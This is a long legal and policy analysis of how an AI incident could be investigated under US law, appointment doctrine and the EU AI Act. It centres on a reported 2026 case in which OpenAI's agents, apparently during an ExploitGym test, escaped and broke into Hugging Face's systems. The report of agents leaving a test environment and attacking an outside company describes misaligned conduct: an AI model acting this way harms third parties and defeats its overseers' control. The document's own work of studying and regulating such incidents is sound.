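The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, comes closest to creating an investigator. The bill would give developers of models that the commerce secretary designates seven days to report certain events, including attempts by a model to evade oversight or get into systems without permission, and near misses in which only luck prevented harm (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It exempts behavior that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, if the model is not in public use and the behavior does not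 suggest that the model would act similarly in use. The Hugging Face attack would probably still be reportable, because ExploitGym was not designed to provoke that behavior.

The secretary could issue subpoenas, take testimony under oath and fine a developer up to $2 million a day. But these powers exist to enforce the reporting duty. A report must describe any known failure of a safeguard, so the secretary could demand records showing what the staff knew. The secretary would have a much weaker case for ordering tests to find a cause that nobody at the company had looked for.

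The bill also gives developers more protection than the NTSB's statute gives airlines. No government could use the information in a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a danger. An agency that wanted to penalize the developer for the incident would have to obtain the evidence independently.

Other bills put more emphasis on prevention:

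- Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill by Moran and Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model. It would also require incident reports.
- Senator Mark Warner's bill aims to improve the "tracking and processing" of AI incidents. It would create incident databases and a risk board at a federal standards agency, and give the National Security Agency access to new models 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*.
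- A 2025 bill would set up a testing program in the Energy Department and define incidents to include loss of control and "scheming behavior," as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports.

None of these three centers on an independent body that would find out why an incident happened. The FRONTIER Act would let an official order an extra private assessment, but that official would work under the commerce secretary.

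### Objections to an AI accident board

One objection is that too many people are already investigating. By November 2026, a Senate subcommittee, the FTC, a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual states all had inquiries touching on the Hugging Face attack, according to *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). Giving one agency priority would solve only part of this problem. The NTSB's investigations generally take priority over those of other federal agencies, but those agencies can still collect their own evidence, and the FBI takes over if a crash looks like an intentional crime. A similar rule for AI would not stop a congressional committee, and it would restrain state officials only if Congress expressly said so.

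Nguyen and colleagues also think that describing agents as "rogue" helps a company shift attention from its managers' decisions. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick 2026) similarly argues that hype about the breach steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. An accident board might draw attention further from managers if it spent a year studying the model and said little about who let the tests continue. The Uber report suggests that a board can avoid this mistake, but Congress would do well to include management decisions, which METR's agreement with OpenAI left out, in the board's mandate.

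Companies worry about what happens to the information they supply. *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database* quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warning that mandatory reporting could burden developers, produce little useful information and supply evidence for lawsuits. But the safety researcher Sean McGregor says in *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without good government statistics, the public will blame careful companies for the harm that careless ones cause.

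Too much confidentiality would defeat the purpose of an accident board, since other developers need to learn from its reports. As a compromise, the NTSB's statute lets the board publish a trade secret if doing so protects health or safety, normally after hearing the company's objections. The FTC has no comparable freedom to publish trade secrets.

Security is a harder problem in AI investigations than in aviation investigations, because a transcript of a successful hack might help someone repeat it. A board that stored copies of model weights would also become a target for thieves. It could reduce both risks by examining the model on the developer's premises, as METR did, and withholding technical details until the affected companies had fixed the flaws.

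Finally, the board would need people who understand frontier models, most of whom work for the developers. Borrowing engineers, as the NTSB does, would help with the workload, but the board would still need enough experts of its own to notice when a company had left something out, as METR did with OpenAI's transcripts.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) began in March 2025, when President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law limited the grounds for firing them in the same terms it uses for NTSB members. Trump alleged none of those grounds and said that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Both sued, but Bedoya later resigned and a judge dismissed his claims as moot (Mayer Brown, 2026). The judge ruled that Slaughter could return to work.

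The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3 on June 29, 2026. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, which had upheld the same protection in 1935 after President Franklin Roosevelt fired a commissioner. Dozens of agencies had relied on the 1935 decision.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who cannot carry out the laws alone and so must be able to dismiss the people who do it for him. Otherwise, Roberts reasoned, voters would not know whom to blame. He also relied on a 1789 debate in which, on his reading, the first Congress recognized the president's power to remove department heads. The FTC was an easy case for the majority because it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues on behalf of the United States.

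Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that no provision of the Constitution gives the president unlimited removal power, and that the Court should leave the matter mainly to Congress and the president, who had been creating protected commissions together since 1887. The dissent also predicted "chaos" for agencies and lower courts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

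The same day, the Court ruled 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, can keep her job while her lawsuit continues, Texas Standard reports. Trump had tried to fire her for cause. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow, based on the administration's failure to let her argue her case. But the Congressional Research Service reads the decision as also upholding the governors' protection, because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition." The early national banks influenced the money supply without full presidential control, and an AI board would have no such history to support its independence.

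The Court in *Slaughter* also did not decide whether Congress can restrict the removal of judges on specialized courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, or whether the president can directly dismiss inferior officers appointed by a department head.

### Does a board that only investigates use executive power?

The most important open question for an AI accident board is what counts as executive power. Chief Justice Roberts declined to define the limits of that power, and both supporters and opponents of the board's independence could cite his opinion.

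A president who wanted to fire the board's members would cite a passage in the opinion that calls investigative and prosecutorial powers "quintessentially executive." Under the same opinion, an agency also uses executive power when it "executes" an instruction from Congress against private parties. A board that enters OpenAI's offices and demands its logs under a federal statute seems to be doing that, even if it never accuses the company of anything.

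The board's members could answer with another passage, which says that Congress may set up "independent agencies to assist it with its functions." Six justices signed that part of the opinion. All of them except Clarence Thomas also joined a section that cites *Buckley v. Valeo*, where the Court had contrasted the power to sue with investigative powers that merely help Congress legislate. The three dissenters would have let Congress protect even the FTC's commissioners.

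These passages are easier to reconcile if an investigation's purpose matters. The FTC investigates companies to find violations it can punish. A board that investigated only to tell Congress why an AI agent had escaped would be doing work a congressional committee could do. On that reading, the members have a respectable argument, but none of the five justices said that a board with its own subpoena power would qualify.

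The NTSB itself might fail the test. It hears appeals from pilots whose licenses the Federal Aviation Administration has suspended, which looks much like the FTC's work of deciding cases. It can also go to court in its own name to enforce a subpoena, and the Court treated discretion to seek relief in court as a core executive power. An AI board would have a better claim to independence if Congress gave it neither power and required it to report to Congress.

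But somebody would still have to enforce the subpoenas. If the Justice Department did, the president could protect a favored developer by ordering the department not to sue. The board could instead ask a congressional committee to issue its own subpoena, which would keep the president out but make the board depend on the majority party.

Congress could go further and put the board in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office. The president appoints that office's head with the Senate's consent, but only Congress can remove him. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that he could not carry out the laws for that reason. An AI board in the same position could investigate and publish its findings, but Congress could never give it the power to regulate.

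A more modest option would let the president dismiss the board's members but protect its lead investigator, who would be an inferior officer, from dismissal. The Supreme Court has twice allowed Congress to limit the dismissal of some inferior officers, most recently in *Morrison v. Olson*. The Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have called those decisions into question.

### The dismissal of an NTSB member

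In May 2025, before the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, President Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, a Democrat and the NTSB's vice chair. Brown sued the following month, arguing that the statute allowed dismissal only for cause. *Slaughter* made that argument much harder to win, although Brown can still say that the NTSB mainly investigates. Because the NTSB also hears pilots' appeals, a ruling against him would not necessarily settle whether the president could dismiss members of a purely investigative AI board at will.

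A president can therefore probably dismiss the members of any AI board modeled closely on the NTSB. Congress would risk little by including the protection from dismissal anyway, as long as the president appoints the members. If the Supreme Court found the clause unconstitutional, it would probably strike out only that clause, as it did with the accounting board.

### Safeguards that don't depend on job protection

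Senators could refuse to confirm a nominee with close ties to a developer. But confirmation gives them no say over dismissals, so a president who disliked an investigation could fire the members and leave their seats empty.

A quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part in a decision, has similar limits. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a quorum could increase the Senate's influence, because an agency cannot act if the Senate confirms too few members. But it also lets the president stop an investigation by dismissing members. In January 2025 Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews government surveillance, leaving it with one member and no quorum. The Chemical Safety Board had the opposite problem. For more than a year from May 2020, its only member could approve reports alone. An AI board could avoid both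 problems by requiring a quorum to adopt conclusions but letting staff collect evidence without one.

Limiting how many members can come from one party does not guarantee a bipartisan board. The FTC's statute allows no more than three of its five commissioners to come from one party, but it does not require the president to fill the other seats. When the Court decided *Slaughter*, the agency had two commissioners, both Republicans. Congress could instead require the board's decisions to win a supermajority that includes at least one member from each party. The president could then stop decisions by firing everyone from the other party, but he could not use the board to issue a one-sided report.

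Procedures written into the statute should last better. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general rules for how agencies work. The statute could require an investigation whenever an agent breaks into an outside company's systems, order the developer to preserve its logs at once, and give the staff a standing right to test the model. A president could appoint members who worked slowly, but they could not lawfully refuse to open a case. Congress would also have to fund the investigations, as the chemical board's experience shows.

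Mandatory publication may be the most useful safeguard. The NTSB usually issues a preliminary report within about a month of a crash and later opens a public file of evidence. Congress could set similar deadlines for an AI board and require its staff to send the factual record to committee members of both parties when it goes to the board. The president could still dismiss the board's members before they voted on a cause, but other investigators would already have the evidence.

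States have more freedom because *Slaughter* concerns only federal officials. If a state's constitution allowed it, the legislature could create an accident board whose members neither the governor nor the president could dismiss at will. The board would still need jurisdiction over the developer, which would be easiest to establish in California. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a framework for investigating AI incidents in Utah from the Aspen Policy Academy, a training program.

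## What happens to an investigation if the investigator was wrongly appointed?

A court can cancel a demand for evidence if the investigator who made it was not validly appointed, but the government can often have a properly appointed official reissue it. The clearest recent example is a dispute over two grand jury subpoenas to the office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James. The dispute began in August 2025 and has reached the Supreme Court.

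### The subpoenas to New York's attorney general

James's office had won civil cases against Donald Trump, for inflating the value of his assets, and against the National Rifle Association. John Sarcone, who was running the US attorney's office in Albany, obtained subpoenas for all of her office's documents about both cases. James asked a court to quash the subpoenas, partly because she thought Sarcone held his post unlawfully.

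A US attorney needs the Senate's consent. When a Senate-confirmed post falls vacant, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 lets three kinds of people fill it, normally for up to 210 days:

- The "first assistant," or chief deputy, takes over automatically.
- The president can instead choose someone whom the Senate has confirmed for another post.
- The president can also choose a senior official with enough experience at the same agency.

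A separate law lets the US attorney general name an interim US attorney for 120 days. After that, the district's judges may choose one.

The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* (2026) describes how the Justice Department tried to use these laws. The last confirmed US attorney in Albany left in February 2025, and Attorney General Pam Bondi made Sarcone the interim replacement. His 120-day term ended on July 14, and the judges declined to appoint anyone. The department then moved the first assistant to another job, gave Sarcone that position, and said he had automatically become acting US attorney. As a backup, it named him a special attorney with all of a US attorney's powers to conduct legal proceedings.

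On January 8, 2026, Judge Lorna Schofield rejected both arguments, quashed the subpoenas and barred Sarcone from the two investigations. Law & Crime's *Pam Bondi's repeated court losses just played right into Letitia James' hands* reports that the department could still have a lawfully authorized attorney reissue the subpoenas without him. The department appealed. About a month after the ruling, the district's judges appointed a new chief prosecutor, whom the department fired within hours, according to CBS News.

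The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld Schofield's ruling 2–1 on August 21. Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that only someone already serving as first assistant when the vacancy arises can take over automatically. Otherwise a president could install almost anyone by naming a new first assistant, and would have no reason to pick someone with the experience the statute requires. The department also cannot use its general power to delegate work to give a special attorney all the duties of a vacant Senate-confirmed office.

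The court suggested that a narrower delegation, covering just these two investigations, might have been lawful. But it would not uphold a subpoena merely because someone could have issued it properly.

Judge Michael Park dissented. He pointed out that the statute says "the first assistant" without saying when that person must have started. He also asked whether Sarcone's delegation would have become lawful if the department had excluded a handful of cases. The criticism is fair because the majority declined to say how much an official can lawfully delegate.

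Schofield refused in March to suspend her ruling during the appeal. The Second Circuit agreed on September 11 to postpone the formal effect of its decision, but kept Sarcone off the investigations. Sauer, Duva and colleagues then asked the Supreme Court to take the case, No. 26-348, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. The justices were due to consider the dispute over acting US attorneys at a private conference on December 4, according to SCOTUSblog's *Justices to consider disputes over transgender servicemembers, E. Jean Carroll’s jury award* (2026). No decision on whether to hear it appears to be public.

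These subpoenas lapsed when the grand jury's service ended in March 2026, so James's office will not have to answer them whatever the justices do. The Second Circuit ruled anyway because the same dispute could arise again and expire before any court had time to settle it.

A related case matters more to developers in California. In August the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the disqualification of Sigal Chattah, who had become Nevada's acting US attorney in the same way (Sutherland, *Trump-Appointed Prosecutor Sigal Chattah Loses Appeals Court Fight*, 2026). The government has asked the Supreme Court to review this ruling too, and Chattah remains in office for now. The Ninth Circuit has also paused an order disqualifying the chief federal prosecutor in Los Angeles (Los Angeles Times, *Appeals court temporarily pauses order disqualifying L.A.’s top federal prosecutor*,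 2026).

### The Comey and James indictments

James also escaped criminal charges because of an invalid appointment. In September 2025 Bondi named Lindsey Halligan, one of Trump's former personal lawyers, interim US attorney in eastern Virginia. Halligan soon obtained indictments charging James with bank fraud and former FBI director James Comey with lying to Congress.

Judge Cameron Currie dismissed both cases that November. The attorney general's 120 days to fill the post had run out under Halligan's predecessor, so Currie held that only the district's judges could fill it. Bondi had tried to save the indictments by giving Halligan a second title, backdated to September, and approving her actions. Currie held that the attorney general could not validate those actions retroactively.

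The trial judge in Nevada, by contrast, disqualified Chattah but kept the indictments (Sheehan, 2026, *Supreme Court to Weigh Chattah's Fight to Lead Nevada Prosecutors*). The outcomes probably differed because Halligan had gone before the grand jury alone, whereas career prosecutors with their own valid authority had handled the Nevada cases. If such a prosecutor had obtained a subpoena for OpenAI's logs, the company would gain little by showing that the head of the office was serving unlawfully.

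The Virginia dismissals left the government free to seek new indictments, but a new grand jury declined to indict James that December, according to the newsletter Executive Functions. Comey has another defense against new charges, because the five-year deadline for charging him passed within days of his indictment. The Justice Department appealed Currie's ruling, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to CBS News.

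### What a court can do about an invalid appointment

Quashing is a good remedy for a demand that the recipient has not yet answered. If the official has already judged a case, a court is more likely to order a new hearing. In *Lucia*, the Supreme Court told the SEC to rehear the case against the investment adviser Raymond Lucia before a different judge or the commissioners. The original judge could not rehear it, even with a proper appointment, because he had already decided it. The Court stressed that Lucia had challenged the judge's appointment in time.

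Courts occasionally let the past acts of wrongly appointed officials stand. In *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Supreme Court treated everything the Federal Election Commission had already done as valid, and gave Congress thirty days to fix the appointments. But a company's objection won't necessarily fail for this reason. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), a Coast Guard member had objected to the appointment of his military appeals judges while his case was before them, and the Court refused the government's request to treat their decision as valid anyway.

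The government's best remedy is usually ratification, in which a validly serving official approves the earlier act. Richard Cordray's first appointment as head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was invalid because President Obama had bypassed the Senate. The Senate later confirmed Cordray, who then ratified his earlier decisions. In *CFPB v. Gordon* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the ratification cured the problem with a lawsuit the bureau had filed before his confirmation.

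Ratification can come too late. In *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994), the Federal Election Commission had asked the Supreme Court to hear a case without the necessary approval from the solicitor general, the government's chief lawyer before the Court. The solicitor general approved the request only after the filing deadline, so the Court dismissed the case. The vacancies statute also forbids ratifying certain acts that only the holder of the vacant office may perform. Neither limit will often matter in an investigation, because few demands for documents have a comparable deadline and agencies can usually delegate the power to send them.

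### Why an invalid protection from dismissal matters less

An official without a valid appointment never had the power to act, whereas a validly appointed official had that power even if Congress unconstitutionally protected the official from being fired. The Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021).

Shareholders in the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wanted to undo an agreement that sent nearly all the companies' profits to the Treasury. They argued that Congress had unlawfully limited the president's power to dismiss the director of the agency that ran the companies. The Supreme Court agreed that the limit was unlawful but would not void the agreement unless the shareholders showed that the limit had harmed them. They might show this if, for example, a court had blocked the president's attempt to fire the director over the agreement, or the president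 had said publicly that he would have fired the director if the statute had allowed it.

Under the majority's rule, an AI accident board's subpoenas would normally remain valid even if a court struck down its members' protection from dismissal. Justice Neil Gorsuch would have set aside the director's actions, as the Court does when an appointment is invalid. His view has some appeal, because it is very hard to prove what a president would have done under a different law.

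The FTC's October 2026 demands to Anthropic and OpenAI are even less vulnerable to a challenge over the commissioners' appointment or their protection from dismissal. The Senate confirms the commissioners, and *Trump v. Slaughter* had removed that protection more than three months before the FTC issued the demands.

### Seila Law and its civil investigative demand

Seila Law, a California law firm that helped clients with debts, won the best-known challenge to an investigative demand on these grounds, but the case still ended badly for the firm. In February 2017 the CFPB sent it a civil investigative demand. The firm asked the bureau to cancel the demand, arguing that a single director whom the president could not freely dismiss had too much power. The bureau declined, the firm refused to comply, and the bureau went to court.

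A trial judge and the Ninth Circuit sided with the bureau. In June 2020 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Seila Law v. CFPB* that the director's protection from dismissal was unconstitutional. But it struck down only that protection, left the bureau's powers intact, and told the lower court to consider whether a later official had ratified the demand.

In July 2020 the bureau's director, Kathleen Kraninger, whom the president could now dismiss at will, ratified the demand and the decision to enforce it. Seila Law argued that nobody could ratify an act the bureau had had no authority to take. The Ninth Circuit disagreed that December, reasoning that only the director's job protection had been unlawful and that the bureau had always had the power to send demands. It ordered the firm to comply, almost four years after the demand arrived.

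After *Collins*, the bureau might not have needed Kraninger's signature. In *CFPB v. Law Offices of Crystal Moroney* (2023), the Second Circuit enforced a demand against a New York debt collection firm because the director was validly appointed and the firm could not show that the director's job protection had affected the investigation.

### When a target can sue early

Seila Law raised its objection in court only after the bureau had sued, but some targets can go to court first. The FTC had challenged a merger by Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, before the agency's own administrative law judge. Axon sued in federal court, arguing that the judge had too much protection from dismissal and that the FTC should not act as both prosecutor and judge. In *Axon v. FTC* (2023), the Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed because a court cannot later undo the injury of being forced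 through an unlawful proceeding, even if the company eventually wins.

The ruling only allowed courts to hear challenges like Axon's while the agency's case was still under way. It did not require judges to halt that case in the meantime, and appeals courts have since disagreed about when they should. The FTC dropped its case against Axon six months after the ruling, so the courts never decided the company's main arguments.

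A company that has only received a civil demand is in a weaker position than Axon was, because it can usually refuse without penalty until a judge orders it to comply. Courts therefore tend to tell it to wait and raise its objections then. But the recipient of a grand jury subpoena can ask a judge to quash it at once, as James did, although a recipient who loses must normally defy the order and be held in contempt before appealing. If a demand is already scaring off a group's supporters, the group can sue early, as the pregnancy centers in New Jersey did. A developer facing an FTC section 6(b) order might also argue that it cannot safely wait, because daily penalties could build up before a judge hears its objections.

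### If OpenAI received a demand from a doubtful investigator

Suppose an AI incident investigator chosen by the director of the federal testing center signed a subpoena for OpenAI's records of the July 19 compromise. The director is not a department head, so the appointment would be invalid if the investigator counted as an officer. OpenAI's lawyers would probably proceed in this order:

1. **Preserve everything.** OpenAI should suspend routine deletion before anyone debates the appointment. The federal crime of destroying records to obstruct an investigation covers any matter within an agency's jurisdiction, so a flaw in one investigator's appointment would be a dangerous excuse. The company would also need the same records for private lawsuits and for Alabama's subpoena.
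2. **Find out who made the decisions.** The company should ask for the appointment papers and the statute behind them. The objection would be much weaker if the commerce secretary had personally approved the subpoena.
3. **Object in writing before the deadline.** A company that stays silent risks losing the argument. It should also raise any ordinary objections, such as excessive breadth, because ratification would not cure those.
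4. **Choose when to go to court.** OpenAI would normally wait for the government to seek enforcement. It could cite *Axon* to sue earlier, but would have a better chance if the investigator could impose penalties without a judge.
5. **Prepare for a second demand.** The secretary could ratify the subpoena or sign a new one within days, and OpenAI would then have to answer on the merits.

The objection would therefore mostly delay the investigation. Delay can help a company a great deal after an AI incident if nobody has made it keep its logs, but helps much less if the logs are safe.

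OpenAI would find it harder to recover evidence it had already handed over. A company that complied without protest has probably given up its objection, but one that complied under a court order can still appeal. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court let the church continue its appeal even though tax investigators already had the tapes they wanted, because a court could still order the government to return or destroy its copies.

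Prosecutors might still be able to use what an investigation found even if the investigator was wrongly appointed. Courts exclude evidence from criminal trials mainly when investigators have violated constitutional rights, such as those under the Fourth Amendment, and much less often for other legal defects. In *United States v. Calandra* (1974), the Supreme Court let a grand jury question a witness about papers that agents had seized illegally. A validly appointed official could also demand the same logs, knowing exactly which ones to ask for.

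A judge might be more willing to stop the investigator from publishing a report, as Judge Cannon did with part of Jack Smith's. But if the investigator had already sent the logs to a congressional committee, an order against the Commerce Department would probably not get them back.

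## Whom can the European Union and the United Kingdom send to investigate?

The European Union can appoint outside experts to test a developer's AI model and can fine a developer that refuses them access. The United Kingdom's testers need the developer's agreement, although a minister can set up a public inquiry with power to compel evidence.

### The AI Act's powers, article by article

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest of these rules cover models with "systemic risk," roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, the rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, even if the company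 is based elsewhere. The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies.

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 55 | Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" |
| 90 | A panel of scientists can alert the AI Office to a risk |
| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information |
| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work |
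| 93 | The Commission can require fixes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* gives no number of days for reporting an incident, but a code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI seems to have met that deadline in July. Commission officials said both companies told them about their incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This partly answers whether OpenAI had told any government agency, a question Representative Casar accused the company of ignoring.

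The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the scientific panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a majority of the panel's members must support the alert, so at least 31 of the 60 would have to agree. The AI Office does not have to act on an alert.

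Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission's demand for information must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. The information must also help the Commission judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. The FTC's demands have a similar limit, but the AI Act's duties are much more relevant to an AI incident than consumer protection law is, because they include managing the risk that a model escapes human control.

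If an evaluation raises serious concern, Article 93 allows the Commission to require the developer to reduce the risk. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

The Commission's *Article 101* allows it to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaches the safety duties, refuses to answer questions or refuses to give access to a model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent for refusing information or access, but Article 101 has only one ceiling. The Commission can impose the fine itself, whereas an American agency normally has to ask a judge to enforce its demands. A developer that objects has to go to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

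These articles do not let the Commission enter a developer's offices or question employees under oath, although a different EU law lets it inspect the premises of large online platforms. It could ask OpenAI in writing who advised in June that ExploitGym did not have to stop, but it could not make that person testify.

The European Commission takes formal complaints under the Act from companies that build their own AI systems on a developer's model. Hugging Face would have no special right to start a case just because the agents attacked it.

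### What changed on August 2, 2026

Developers have had to follow the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In the meantime, it held what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. It says it will use its new powers where those talks are not enough.

Before August the Commission depended on invitations from developers, much as METR does. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, in May 2026, but that Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it.

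The date also matters for the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's duties already applied when its agents attacked in July, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2. OpenAI could argue that a fine for the attack would punish it retroactively. The Commission could reply that the Act had only postponed enforcement, or it could avoid the argument by focusing on failures that continued after August 2, such as an inadequate risk assessment.

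### How an outside expert would get access

Suppose OpenAI's written answers did not explain why its agents escaped. Under the Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office could evaluate a model after consulting a board of national representatives. It could do so only if the answers were insufficient to judge compliance or the model might pose a systemic risk at EU level. A panel alert would help establish the systemic risk, but the article does not require one.

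The European Commission could then choose an outsider to do the testing. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission published on the day OpenAI disclosed the attack, allows three ways to do this. The Commission can select experts through an open call, which it can also use to build a standing list. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts under the EU's ordinary purchasing rules.

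OpenAI would have no vote on an expert's appointment, but it could object in writing that the expert lacked independence or the necessary skills. The regulation mentions ending the appointment only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves this, and even then the Commission would not have to end it.

The rule on independence could be awkward to apply. The Commission has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous twelve months. Its list of scientific panel members includes Hjalmar Wijk of METR, one of the three researchers who examined the attack at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research. Both organizations now have agreements with OpenAI. The regulation does not automatically exclude people with such ties, which is sensible, because almost anyone who has examined a frontier model from the inside needed a contract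 to do it.

The expert could get far more access than METR did. The Commission's decision can require access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The expert could inspect and change the state of the system while using the model. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would show what the expert was testing.

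The expert could use this access to try to reproduce the behavior, which METR could not try with the research model. Records of the original attack would have to come through a demand for information. But these articles do not expressly require a developer to keep a model or its logs available after an incident, so both could be unavailable by the time the expert arrives.

The expert must keep trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential. METR negotiated with OpenAI for the right to publish, but an expert working for the Commission would need the Commission's permission to publish and might be able to say less.

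The Commission would decide what to do with the expert's findings. Before fining OpenAI, it would have to send the company its preliminary conclusions and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. In an emergency, the Commission could temporarily keep a model off the market without first opening a formal case, provided it had initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

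It may struggle to do all this with its present staff. Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small and cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) add that the Act splits enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities, which could delay a response to an incident involving an agent.

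### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. It sent information requests to more than 30 companies, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Some requests covered copyright and training data. Others covered security, outside testing and how developers monitor their models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

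The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on October 9. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had sent specific questions about the incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic on Friday, November 6. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission approached the companies in October.

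Virkkunen wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which of them had taken place in Europe and which models had caused them. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen also thought that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, a stricter reporting deadline would not help much, because companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

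Both companies' replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against them as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission does not appear to have opened a formal case yet, and there is no public sign that it has appointed an expert or demanded access to a model.

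The Commission can gather evidence without opening a case, because the July regulation lets it demand information and evaluate models. It would need formal proceedings to impose a fine, but these would also raise the political stakes, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

### Does the research exemption cover a test that escapes?

OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that the Act does not apply to these incidents. Article 2(8), which Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* quotes, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. ExploitGym was a test, and most of the attacking agents ran on the unreleased research model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping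 before release.

The Commission has a different view. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said it would not apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This makes sense as policy, because the exemption assumes that a test stays inside the laboratory. But it is harder to find in the text, because Article 2(8) depends on whether the model is on the market, and leaving the test environment does not put it there.

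*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which might also help the Commission. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval, so it is a poor fit for an accidental attack on another company.

The Commission could also rely on Article 55, which requires developers to manage risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale. People familiar with the planned cases told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under this argument, the Commission would not have to claim that an escape ends the exemption. But a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI's duties for the models it sells extend to a separate model it has never released.

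*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) offers another way to bring unreleased models under the Act. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU, so internal use might be enough. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but do not override it, treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system in service. The recital exempts some purely internal uses, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the exemption does not cover systemic-risk models.

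This argument would apply to the research model only if OpenAI had already put the model to use, for example by letting staff in Europe use it or its output. Pistillo considers the whole question open and thinks testing before internal use probably falls outside the Act. The Commission would need to ask OpenAI how it had used the model before the attack.

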